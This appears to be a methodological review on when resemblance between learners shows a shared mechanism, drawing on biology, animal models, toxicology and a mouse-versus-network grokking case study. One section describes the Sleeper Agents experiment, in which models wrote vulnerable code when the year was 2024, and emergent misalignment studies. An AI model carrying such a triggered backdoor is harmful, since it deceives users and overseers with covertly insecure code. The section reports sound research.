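Insects show why none of these criteria is necessary or sufficient. Crickets and grasshoppers add most of their segments one at a time, using a cycle that is synchronised between neighbouring cells and gradually slows. DiFrisco and Jaeger call this "strikingly similar (although not homologous)" to the vertebrate process. Fruit flies, by contrast, mark out their segments almost simultaneously, before the embryo grows longer. Yet the fruit fly and cricket processes are homologous across insects as a whole, because the fruit fly's evolved from one like the cricket's. Some beetles and true bugs still form their front segments together and their rear ones in sequence.

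A cricket's segmentation works more like a zebrafish's, although it shares a more recent origin with a fruit fly's. Zebrafish would therefore be more useful than fruit flies for predicting how a slower cycle would affect a cricket. For claims about mechanism, a convergent process can be a better guide than a homologous one.

This is encouraging for comparisons between a mouse and a network, which have no common ancestor. It also means researchers can't simply apply the criteria for homology to them. Transitional forms are good evidence in biology because they suggest how one process became the other. A researcher can build learners partway between two designs, as Zhong and colleagues did when they varied attention in small steps, but this shows where the mechanism changes and isn't evidence of a shared origin.

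### Animal models of disease

Medical researchers need to know whether a treatment that works in an animal will work in people. For mental disorders, they usually judge an animal model by three criteria that the psychologist Paul Willner proposed in 1984:

- Face validity means that the animal's behaviour resembles the patient's symptoms.
- Predictive validity means that treatments have corresponding effects in the animal and the patient.
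- Construct validity means that the model captures the process behind the disorder, and that researchers can interpret it unambiguously.

Similar learning curves give a comparison between learners something like face validity, and matched interventions give it predictive validity. Claiming that the learners share a mechanism means claiming construct validity.

*Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* describes Willner's strict version of predictive validity, under which a model of depression should respond to every effective drug, across several chemical types, and not to drugs that don't work. Drugs that are more potent in patients should also be more potent in the model.

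The forced swim test shows how hard it is to establish a shared mechanism. Roger Porsolt and colleagues introduced it in 1977. They put a rat in a cylinder of water it could not escape, and put it back the next day. The rat spent much of the second session floating, and antidepressants made it struggle for longer. They interpreted the floating as a sign of despair.

In a plausible rival explanation, Marc Molendijk and Ron de Kloet argued in 2015 that a rat floats in the forced swim test because it has learned that struggling is useless and that floating saves energy. Antidepressants also reduce floating within a day, although patients usually need weeks to improve. Stimulants that do not treat depression can reduce floating too, and the original test often missed selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a major class of antidepressants. In 1995, Michael Detke and colleagues made these inhibitors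 detectable by scoring swimming and climbing separately. The new scoring was useful, but they devised it knowing which drugs it had to detect, so its success with those drugs was more an accommodation of known results than a prediction.

*Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* (2026) points out that rodent tests for depression measure behaviours that people do not show, and that researchers accept the tests mainly because existing antidepressants reverse those behaviours. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. If ten known drugs all raise serotonin, ten successes show little more than one, and a new drug that works differently might fail in rats but still help patients.

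*Animal Models of Depression* reports that many models of depression fail at least one of the three criteria, and *Logical fallacies in animal model research* notes that no standard for validity is universally accepted. In *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, Belzung and Lemoine (2011) expanded the list to five. They made mechanistic validity a separate criterion and added a requirement that the condition's triggers in the animal correspond to its triggers in people. They also scored the choice of species, with a monkey rating higher than a fruit fly. A neural network would presumably score nothing on that criterion, even if it learned as people do.

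### Model organisms in AI

Biologists intensively study model organisms, such as the fruit fly, to learn about other species. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues borrowed the term for AI models deliberately trained to have a fault.

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden weaknesses when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. The experiment does not show that a model would acquire the behaviour in ordinary training, or that the same internal process would produce it if one did.

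There is more evidence for emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training leads to broad misbehaviour. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models. It is therefore not limited to one family, but this is still a similarity in behaviour.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* goes further by intervening on three models trained from the same base model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. In each model, the experiment replaced the output of the five attention heads most strongly linked to misalignment with the output of the same heads in the base model. An automated judge then counted misaligned answers.

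| Harmful training | No replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so disturbing those layers does not by itself explain the drop. The selected heads contribute to the fault, though less in the medical model, where more than half of the misbehaviour remained.

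A second experiment transplanted the output of the three heads that all the models had in common. It measured how strongly each model preferred a fixed set of misaligned answers to aligned ones. For the financial model this preference was 0.013. It fell to −0.107 with the base model's output in those heads, and rose to −0.037 with the medical model's. The transplant therefore restored about

(−0.037 + 0.107) / (0.013 + 0.107) = 58%

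of the lost preference. Averaged over the test questions, the six possible transplants restored between 59% and 119%.

A successful transplant is better evidence than finding heads in the same location. But this one used only nine questions, and the medical model had written all the answers. It also measured a preference between given answers, and the models might behave differently when writing their own. As a control, replacing the medical model's five heads in a model trained on harmless medical advice changed almost nothing. This is somewhat reassuring, but harmless training may have changed those heads so little that replacing them would have had almost no effect anyway.

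The experiment is good evidence that the fault works in a partly similar way in all three models, though this could be because they share a base model.

### Key events in toxicology

Toxicologists have a more explicit procedure, because regulators must decide whether a chemical that harms rats is likely to harm people. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme developed it. Alan Boobis and colleagues published guidance for cancer in 2006 and for other effects in 2008, and Meek, Boobis and colleagues (2013) updated the procedure in *New developments in the evolution and application of the WHO/IPCS framework*.

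The procedure concerns a chemical's mode of action, the series of key events that leads from exposure to harm. A key event is a measurable step that is necessary for the harm but may not be sufficient alone. A mode of action is less detailed than a full mechanism. For example, toxicologists may know that a chemical kills bladder cells without knowing which molecule it acts on.

The analysis has roughly five parts:

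1. List the key events for every reasonably plausible mode of action.
2. Check their order. An event that appears only after the harm cannot have caused it.
3. Check the doses. An event that occurs only at higher doses than the harm cannot be necessary for it.
4. Prevent or reverse an event and see whether the later ones stop.
5. Go through the events one by one and ask whether each could happen in people, and at what exposure.

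Meek and colleagues recommend comparing rival modes of action, with particular attention to evidence that conflicts with each. In one of their examples, a chemical might cause tumours either by damaging DNA directly or by killing cells, which leads to mutations as the tissue regrows. All of the genetic evidence fits the cell-killing explanation, but some of it conflicts with direct DNA damage.

The last part does not always have a yes-or-no answer. Cacodylic acid, an arsenic compound, causes bladder tumours in rats. Rats convert it into a toxic form in their urine, which kills cells in the bladder lining. The lining regrows repeatedly until tumours develop. Human bladder cells are about as sensitive to the toxic form in the laboratory, but people appear to produce less of it. The mode of action could therefore operate in people at a high enough exposure, and regulators have to allow for the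 difference between rats and people when they set a safe dose.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) warns in *Species Differences in Thyroid, Kidney and Urinary Bladder Carcinogenesis* (1999) that rodent tumours at the same site generally look alike whatever caused them. Tumours from chemicals with fundamentally different mechanisms may therefore be impossible to tell apart under a microscope, so toxicologists don't rely on appearance to judge whether two chemicals share a mechanism.

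### Kidney tumours in male rats

Several chemicals, including limonene from citrus peel and some petrol additives, cause kidney tumours in male rats but not in female rats or mice. The accepted explanation has four main steps:

1. The chemical, or something the body makes from it, binds to α2u-globulin, a small protein that adult male rats make in the liver and partly reabsorb in the kidney.
2. The kidney breaks the protein down more slowly, and it builds up in droplets inside the cells.
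3. The overloaded cells die, and other cells divide to replace them.
4. This continues for much of the rat's life, and the repeated division sometimes leads to tumours.

The best evidence comes from animals that differ in the protein. Male rats have roughly 120 times as much of it in their kidneys as females, but males of the NBR strain do not make it in the liver. In 1991, Daniel Dietrich and James Swenberg gave NBR males and ordinary males a carcinogen to start tumours, followed by limonene. Limonene promoted tumours only in the ordinary males. Lois Lehman-McKeeman and a colleague later gave limonene to mice that carried the rat gene for the protein. It produced droplets in their kidneys, which it does not do in ordinary mice. The protein is thus necessary for limonene to promote the tumours and, in mice, enough to make limonene cause the early damage.

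People make proteins related to α2u-globulin, but Susan Borghoff and William Lagarde found nothing in human kidneys that matched it in quantity or in its ability to bind these chemicals. Mice have a protein whose sequence is about 90% the same as the rat's, yet they do not get the disease, so relatedness alone is a poor guide. According to IARC, the binding pockets of the rat and mouse proteins have a similar volume but very different shapes. Two of the amino acids that make the rat's pocket round are different in the mouse, whose pocket is long and flat and accepts fewer chemicals.

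The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepted in 1991 that these tumours do not predict cancer in people. *Interpretation of male rat renal tubule tumors* describes this as an exception to the usual assumption that a chemical that causes tumours in animals may also cause them in people. IARC makes the same assumption, and sets it aside only when there is strong and consistent evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans. Meek and colleagues say such cases are rare.

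Some findings do not fit this explanation well. Borghoff and colleagues found in 2001 that a low dose of tert-butyl alcohol increased cell division in male rats' kidneys without a measurable increase in droplets. If droplets cause the cell division, they should increase at that dose or a lower one, though the droplet measurement may have been less sensitive than the measurement of cell division. Doi, Hill and colleagues (2007) reported that some chemicals tested by the US National Toxicology Program caused far fewer tumours than the kidney damage would suggest.

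Ronald Melnick and Michael Kohn proposed a rival account, in which the protein causes damage by carrying the chemical into the kidney. The experiments with females and NBR rats cannot rule this out, because the protein is necessary in both accounts. If the build-up of protein is harmful, people are safe from this mode of action, but if the chemical itself is harmful, a large enough dose might reach a person's kidney cells without the protein and damage them. Most toxicologists prefer the build-up account, and *Specific effects on kidneys relevant for performing a dietary cumulative risk assessment* (2025) still describes the disease as having no human counterpart.

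The exemption covers only one mode of action, so a chemical that causes the droplets can still be dangerous in other ways. Potassium bromate produces droplets in male rats, but it also damages genes, and it causes kidney tumours in female rats too. *New aspects in deriving health-based guidance values for bromate* therefore uses the rat tumours to estimate the risk to people.

### Learners without common descent

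These fields all distrust resemblance, but they ask for different things in its place and rely on common descent in different ways.

| Field | Evidence required beyond resemblance | Part played by common descent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative biology | Position, intermediate forms and agreement with the family tree | It is the claim under test |
| Animal models of disease | The same response to many treatments, and a common cause | It makes some species better choices |
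| Model organisms in AI | Parts that can be removed or transplanted with the expected effect | A common base model makes parts comparable |
| Toxicology | Key events in the right order and at the right doses, which can be blocked, and which could occur in people | It helps justify assuming that animal results apply |

Toxicology's standard is the most useful for comparing learners because researchers can carry out steps 1 to 4 separately in each system. For emergent misalignment, the key events might be training on harmful examples, a change in certain attention heads, a shift in the model's internal activity, and finally misbehaviour in unrelated conversations. A researcher could save copies of the model during training and check whether the events occur in that order. Diluting the harmful examples with harmless ones would show whether misbehaviour ever appears at a dose too low to cause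 the internal shift. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* blocks a proposed event but doesn't report its timing or vary the dose.

Toxicologists usually assume that animal results apply to people, but this kind of assumption is harder to justify for learning systems. Rats and people inherited most of their organs from a common ancestor, so toxicologists can expect similarity before anyone tests a chemical. A mouse and a neural network have no shared ancestry to support the same expectation. A safety team might still assume that a fault in one model will appear in another, because wrongly dismissing it could be harmful, but this precaution isn't evidence that the models share a mechanism.

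It is also harder to show that a part is missing. Toxicologists could name one protein and look for it in human kidneys. A network has no synapses or neurotransmitters, so searching it for the physical parts found in a mouse would always fail and would rule out every shared mechanism. Meek and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that people have neither the target nor a functional equivalent. Researchers comparing learners would have to define a functional equivalent in advance, for instance as any component whose removal abolishes the same step and leaves the others intact.

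Differences in dose matter even when every key event can occur in both systems. A model organism fine-tuned entirely on harmful advice is like a rat on a very high dose. A production model may be trained on only a few such examples among billions, so it might never develop the fault even if it could do so in the same way.

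## A worked example: delayed generalisation in mice and networks

In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar and colleagues asked whether an animal's brain keeps learning a task after performance levels off, as some networks do before grokking (delayed generalisation). They reanalysed recordings from a part of the mouse brain that processes smells and found changes like those in a simple network. They cautiously describe this as a glimpse of shared structure. Showing that mice and networks keep learning by the same process would require much stronger evidence.

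### Four mice and a target smell

The recordings come from Berners-Lee, Shtrahman and colleagues' *Experience-dependent evolution of odor mixture representations in piriform cortex* (2023). They taught four mice to recognise a target smell made of three chemicals. Each of the other smells combined three of 13 different chemicals. The mice licked one spout for the target and another for everything else, and correct choices earned water.

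The mice mastered the task in about a week and then kept practising for roughly 18 more days, a phase psychologists call overtraining. During overtraining, the mice became neither more accurate nor faster. Each day, the experimenters recorded between 3 and 30 neurons in the posterior piriform cortex, a region involved in learning about smells.

Berners-Lee and colleagues then trained a decoder, a simple statistical classifier, to tell from these neurons whether a mouse had smelled the target. The decoder did better on later days of overtraining. When the researchers shuffled the order of the days, they rarely found such a strong trend (p < 0.02).

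Three of the mice later classified harder mixtures, called probes, which contained one chemical from the target and two others. The correct response was to treat them as non-targets. The mice were right more often when the activity for targets and non-targets had been more distinct over the previous ten trials.

### The reanalysis and the network

Kumar and colleagues measured the correlation between the activity for target and non-target smells. A more negative correlation means that the two are more distinct. Between the first three and last three days of overtraining, it fell from −0.04 to −0.49 in one mouse, from −0.12 to −0.55 in another and from −0.28 to −0.69 in a third, but rose slightly in the fourth, from −0.18 to −0.11.

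They also measured the margin, which is the distance between a classifier's boundary and the examples nearest to it. If *φ*(*x*) is the activity for smell *x*, and *y* is +1 for the target and −1 for anything else, then

margin = 1/|*w*|, where *w* is the shortest vector with *y* (*w* · *φ*(*x*)) ≥ 1 for every *x*

Suppose that one neuron's activity, relative to its average, is at least 1 for the target and at most −1 for other smells, so the margin is 1. If these values become 2 and −2, the margin doubles, although the classifier was already perfect. Single trials are noisy, so Kumar and colleagues tracked the average distance from the decision boundary for the closest 1% and 5% of trials. Both averages grew during overtraining. A wider margin could eventually let a mouse classify a difficult new smell correctly even though its accuracy on ordinary smells had not changed.

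Their network had one hidden layer and learned to separate one target from 200 other mixtures. Its training loss had levelled off by about epoch 1,000. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the margin kept growing and accuracy on probes rose abruptly, although the network never trained on them.

The network continued to learn because of its loss function. Kumar and colleagues used cross-entropy, which for each example is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. As in Prieto and colleagues' networks, this loss can keep falling after every training answer is right, in this case as the margin widens. Kumar and colleagues then replaced it with the hinge loss, which falls to zero once an example is far enough from the boundary. With this loss, the margin and the probe loss stopped improving at about the same time as the training loss. This is good causal evidence about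 the network, but they did no equivalent experiment in mice.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from mice is observational and call it suggestive rather than conclusive. It comes from a small number of neurons, one brain area and one kind of task. Nobody recorded the neurons during the first week, so the data cannot show how much the representations had already changed by the time the mice mastered the task.

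### What the results can distinguish

The mouse data do not show delayed generalisation. The mice first met probes late in the experiment, so they might have classified them just as well on the day they mastered the task. They also earned water for correct answers on probes and improved with practice, so probes soon stopped testing generalisation. Kumar and colleagues write that mice with more overtraining tended to do better on held-out smells. But the relationship Berners-Lee and colleagues report is between trials, and three mice are too few to reveal much about the length of overtraining.

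Better decoding, more distinct activity and a wider margin are also largely the same observation. All three improve when the two classes move apart relative to the noise, and they come from the same recordings. Several rival explanations predict that change:

- **Exposure.** The target was both the most frequent smell and the most rewarded, and Berners-Lee and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two effects.
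- **Attention.** A mouse that attends more closely may have more distinct activity and make fewer mistakes. Ups and downs in attention would also explain why distinct activity came just before correct answers on probes.
- **Learning from mistakes.** The mice reached about 90% accuracy, so they still made errors from which they could learn. The network had no training errors left.
- **Different neurons.** The experimenters moved the electrodes slightly each day. They think it unlikely that a change of cell layer caused the trend, because the move was probably towards cells that are less selective for smells, but they cannot rule it out.

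One finding fits a general improvement in the cortex better than it fits the network. Each day, Berners-Lee and colleagues chose new non-target mixtures to repeat several times. During overtraining, more neurons came to distinguish these mixtures from other non-targets, although the mice gained nothing by telling them apart. A wider margin between target and non-target would not obviously produce this change.

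Representational drift, the gradual change in how neurons respond to the same stimulus, is a weaker alternative explanation. According to *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, drift should resemble a random walk if it comes only from unstable synapses, but may have a direction if it depends on experience. Drift with a direction could steadily separate the responses to two classes of smell, but a random walk should not. The change probably did not originate in the olfactory bulb, which supplies the cortex's input, since *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses there over months.

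The reanalysis has two further weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues left out the last few days of one mouse's data because decoding had fallen far below chance while the mouse still performed well. Berners-Lee and colleagues kept those days. Kumar and colleagues also counted spikes in the last half-second of a 2.5-second response period, although the mice typically licked about half a second after the smell began. The difference between classes could therefore partly reflect licking or reward. The original decoding result is less open to this objection because it was based on earlier activity and held after neurons that responded to licking were removed.

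| Result | What it counts against | What it still fits |
|---|---|---|
| Target and non-target activity separates | No change after mastery, or purely random drift | Exposure, attention, learning from mistakes |
| The margin grows | The same, with little independent weight | The same |
| Distinct activity precedes correct answers on probes | A cortical signal unrelated to behaviour | Changes in attention |
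| The hinge loss stops late learning | Other causes of late learning in this network | Any explanation of the mouse data |

Suppose the separation has a probability of 0.8 if mice and networks share the process, and 0.5 if they do not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, which would raise the probability of a shared process from 20% to 29%.

The comparison with grokking is also less specific than it looks, because some networks' representations start improving before the late stages of training. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), between 5% and 50% of the improvement on test examples came before grokking began. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) states that, outside algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic, researchers have produced grokking only by making the starting weights much larger. It also describes a looser phenomenon, in which other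 useful properties improve after test performance has levelled off. The mouse data resemble this more than they resemble grokking.

Later research on mice mostly concerns the beginning of learning. *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning* (Drieu, 2025) and *Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (OneNeuro, 2025) both support Moore and Kuchibhotla's view that animals learn faster than their performance suggests. Whether the cortex keeps learning after mastery is a separate question.

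### The overtraining reversal effect

If an experimenter swaps the rewarded and unrewarded answers, animals with extra training on the original task sometimes learn the new one faster. L. S. Reid reported this overtraining reversal effect in rats in 1953. It seems surprising because one might expect more practice to make a habit harder to break. Psychologists have long explained it by attention, arguing that an overtrained animal has learned which feature matters and only has to change its response to it.

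Kumar and colleagues offer an explanation based on representations. In their model, a linear network with two layers, *f* is the network's output in the direction of the correct answer *y*, and *K* measures how well the hidden layer represents the distinction the task requires:

*K* = √(1 + *γ*²*f*²)

The constant *γ* sets how much the hidden layer changes during learning. After the reversal, the network gets a new output, which at first learns at a rate proportional to *K* + 1. Longer training raises *f* and therefore *K*, so the network learns the reversed task faster.

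The size of this effect depends on when training counts as complete. With *γ* and *y* both equal to 1, the initial rate is 2 for an untrained network and 2.41 for a fully trained one. A network that stopped training when *f* reached 0.9 has a rate of 2.35, so overtraining would make it only 3% faster. A larger *γ* would raise that gain to at most about 11%. If the network's answers already look perfect when *f* is 0.5, the gain is 14% with *γ* equal to 1. The model can therefore produce a sizeable overtraining effect only if performance levels off well before *f* does, and nobody has measured the equivalent of *f* in these animals.

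Kumar and colleagues simulated reversal after 0, 25 and 100 steps of training, and more training helped. In the first version of their paper, they had compared only a trained network with an untrained one. That comparison shows that training helps but cannot show that overtraining does.

The explanation accounts for an effect that psychologists had known about for decades, so it is not a prediction. Kumar and colleagues also note a debate about whether the effect occurs in all species and tasks, citing experiments on cats and monkeys. The debate matters because they say late learning should speed up the reversal of any learned task. If some animals do not show the effect, the theory needs to predict which ones should.

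Fast reversal can have other causes too. In *Neurogenesis-mediated forgetting minimizes proactive interference*, mice that exercised after learning where a platform was in a pool remembered the location less well and learned a new one faster. In networks, extra training may even be a disadvantage, judging by the title of *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025).

A riskier prediction would be which mice reverse fastest after the same amount of overtraining. An experimenter could base it on how distinct each mouse's target and non-target activity had become.

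### A test of the claim

In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues propose a better version of the mouse experiment, which nobody appears to have run. It would use several target smells, record hundreds of neurons and include probes from the first day of training. This would show whether the mice really become successful on new smells late. But it would mainly observe the mice more closely, without changing the supposed cause of late learning.

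Feedback is easier to control in both mice and networks than a loss function, because a mouse has no loss function that an experimenter can replace. Once the learners have mastered the task, the experimenter could continue training one group and give another the same smells without any task or feedback. The plan below combines this intervention with the original proposal.

| Part of the plan | Entry | Origin |
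|---|---|---|
| Level claimed | Feedback continues to widen the margin after accuracy levels off, and this improves performance on new smells. The claim does not cover the learning rule. | Hypothesis from Kumar and colleagues, with the role of feedback and the limit on its scope added |
| Task and recordings | Several targets, probes from the first day, and hundreds of neurons on at least ten consecutive days | Kumar and colleagues |
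| Intervention in mice | After mastery, 18 days of training with feedback, or of the same smells and as much water but no task | Addition |
| Intervention in networks | The same inputs, with or without the correct answers | Addition |
| Predicted effect in networks | Feedback improves probe accuracy by 20 points more than exposure does | Addition |
| Predicted effect in mice | Decoding improves and the classes separate after accuracy levels off | Kumar and colleagues |
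| Predicted effect in mice | Feedback has the same 20-point advantage on probes | Addition |
| Prediction from exposure | Both groups of mice improve equally | Addition |
| Prediction from attention | The classes separate during the task, but much less when the same mice smell the mixtures passively | Addition |
| Prediction from random drift | Responses change, but the classes do not steadily separate in either group | Addition |
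| Equivalence margin | 10 points between the advantage in mice and in networks | Addition |
| Failure outcome | The 90% confidence interval for that difference lies wholly outside the margin | Addition |

The figures of 20 and 10 points are only examples. The researcher would train the networks first, register their advantage, and set the equivalence margin small enough to exclude the rivals' predictions. The networks cannot learn without correct answers, so the researcher can test the effect of exposure only in the mice.

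The researcher must also decide in advance how days correspond to epochs. The mice had about 18 days of overtraining after 8 days of learning, or 2.25 times as long. The network trained for 8,000 extra epochs after an initial 1,000, or eight times as long. At the mice's ratio, the network would stop at about epoch 3,250, perhaps before it had finished improving on the probes.

Kumar and colleagues suggest one probe of each type in every 200 trials, so that the mice don't learn from the probes. With three-chemical smells, that is only two probes a day, too few to measure a change in accuracy. Ten a day, with no reward or other feedback, would give 50 in a five-day test before the intervention and another 50 afterwards. Both groups would do the task during these tests, and the networks would follow the same schedule.

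If the improvement varies between mice with a standard deviation of 12 points, the experiment needs about 25 mice in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true effects are equal. With that many mice, a measured advantage of 2 points would put the difference from the networks between about 12 and 24 points, so the claim would fail. A measured advantage of 12 points would be inconclusive.

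### What each outcome would justify

| Pattern of results | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| With feedback, classes separate and probe accuracy rises late, by a similar amount in mice and networks | Good evidence for the claim at the level stated |
| The same pattern, but the amounts clearly differ | Feedback drives late learning in both, but the network is a poor model of its size |
| Both groups of mice improve equally | Exposure is enough, and the claim fails |
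| Mice succeed on probes as soon as they master the task | There is no delayed generalisation to explain |
| Classes separate, but probe accuracy does not rise | The cortex continues to change, without the predicted benefit |
| Classes separate only while the mice do the task | Attention is the better explanation |
| Probe accuracy rises without any separation | The improvement probably depends on another part of the brain |

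The result in the first row would count strongly against exposure and random drift, because neither predicts an advantage for feedback. It would count against attention only if the separation also remained when the mice smelled the mixtures passively. Learning from mistakes would remain a possible explanation, since feedback also lets a mouse detect its errors. The researcher could test this by checking whether mice that made almost no errors during overtraining improved as much as the others.
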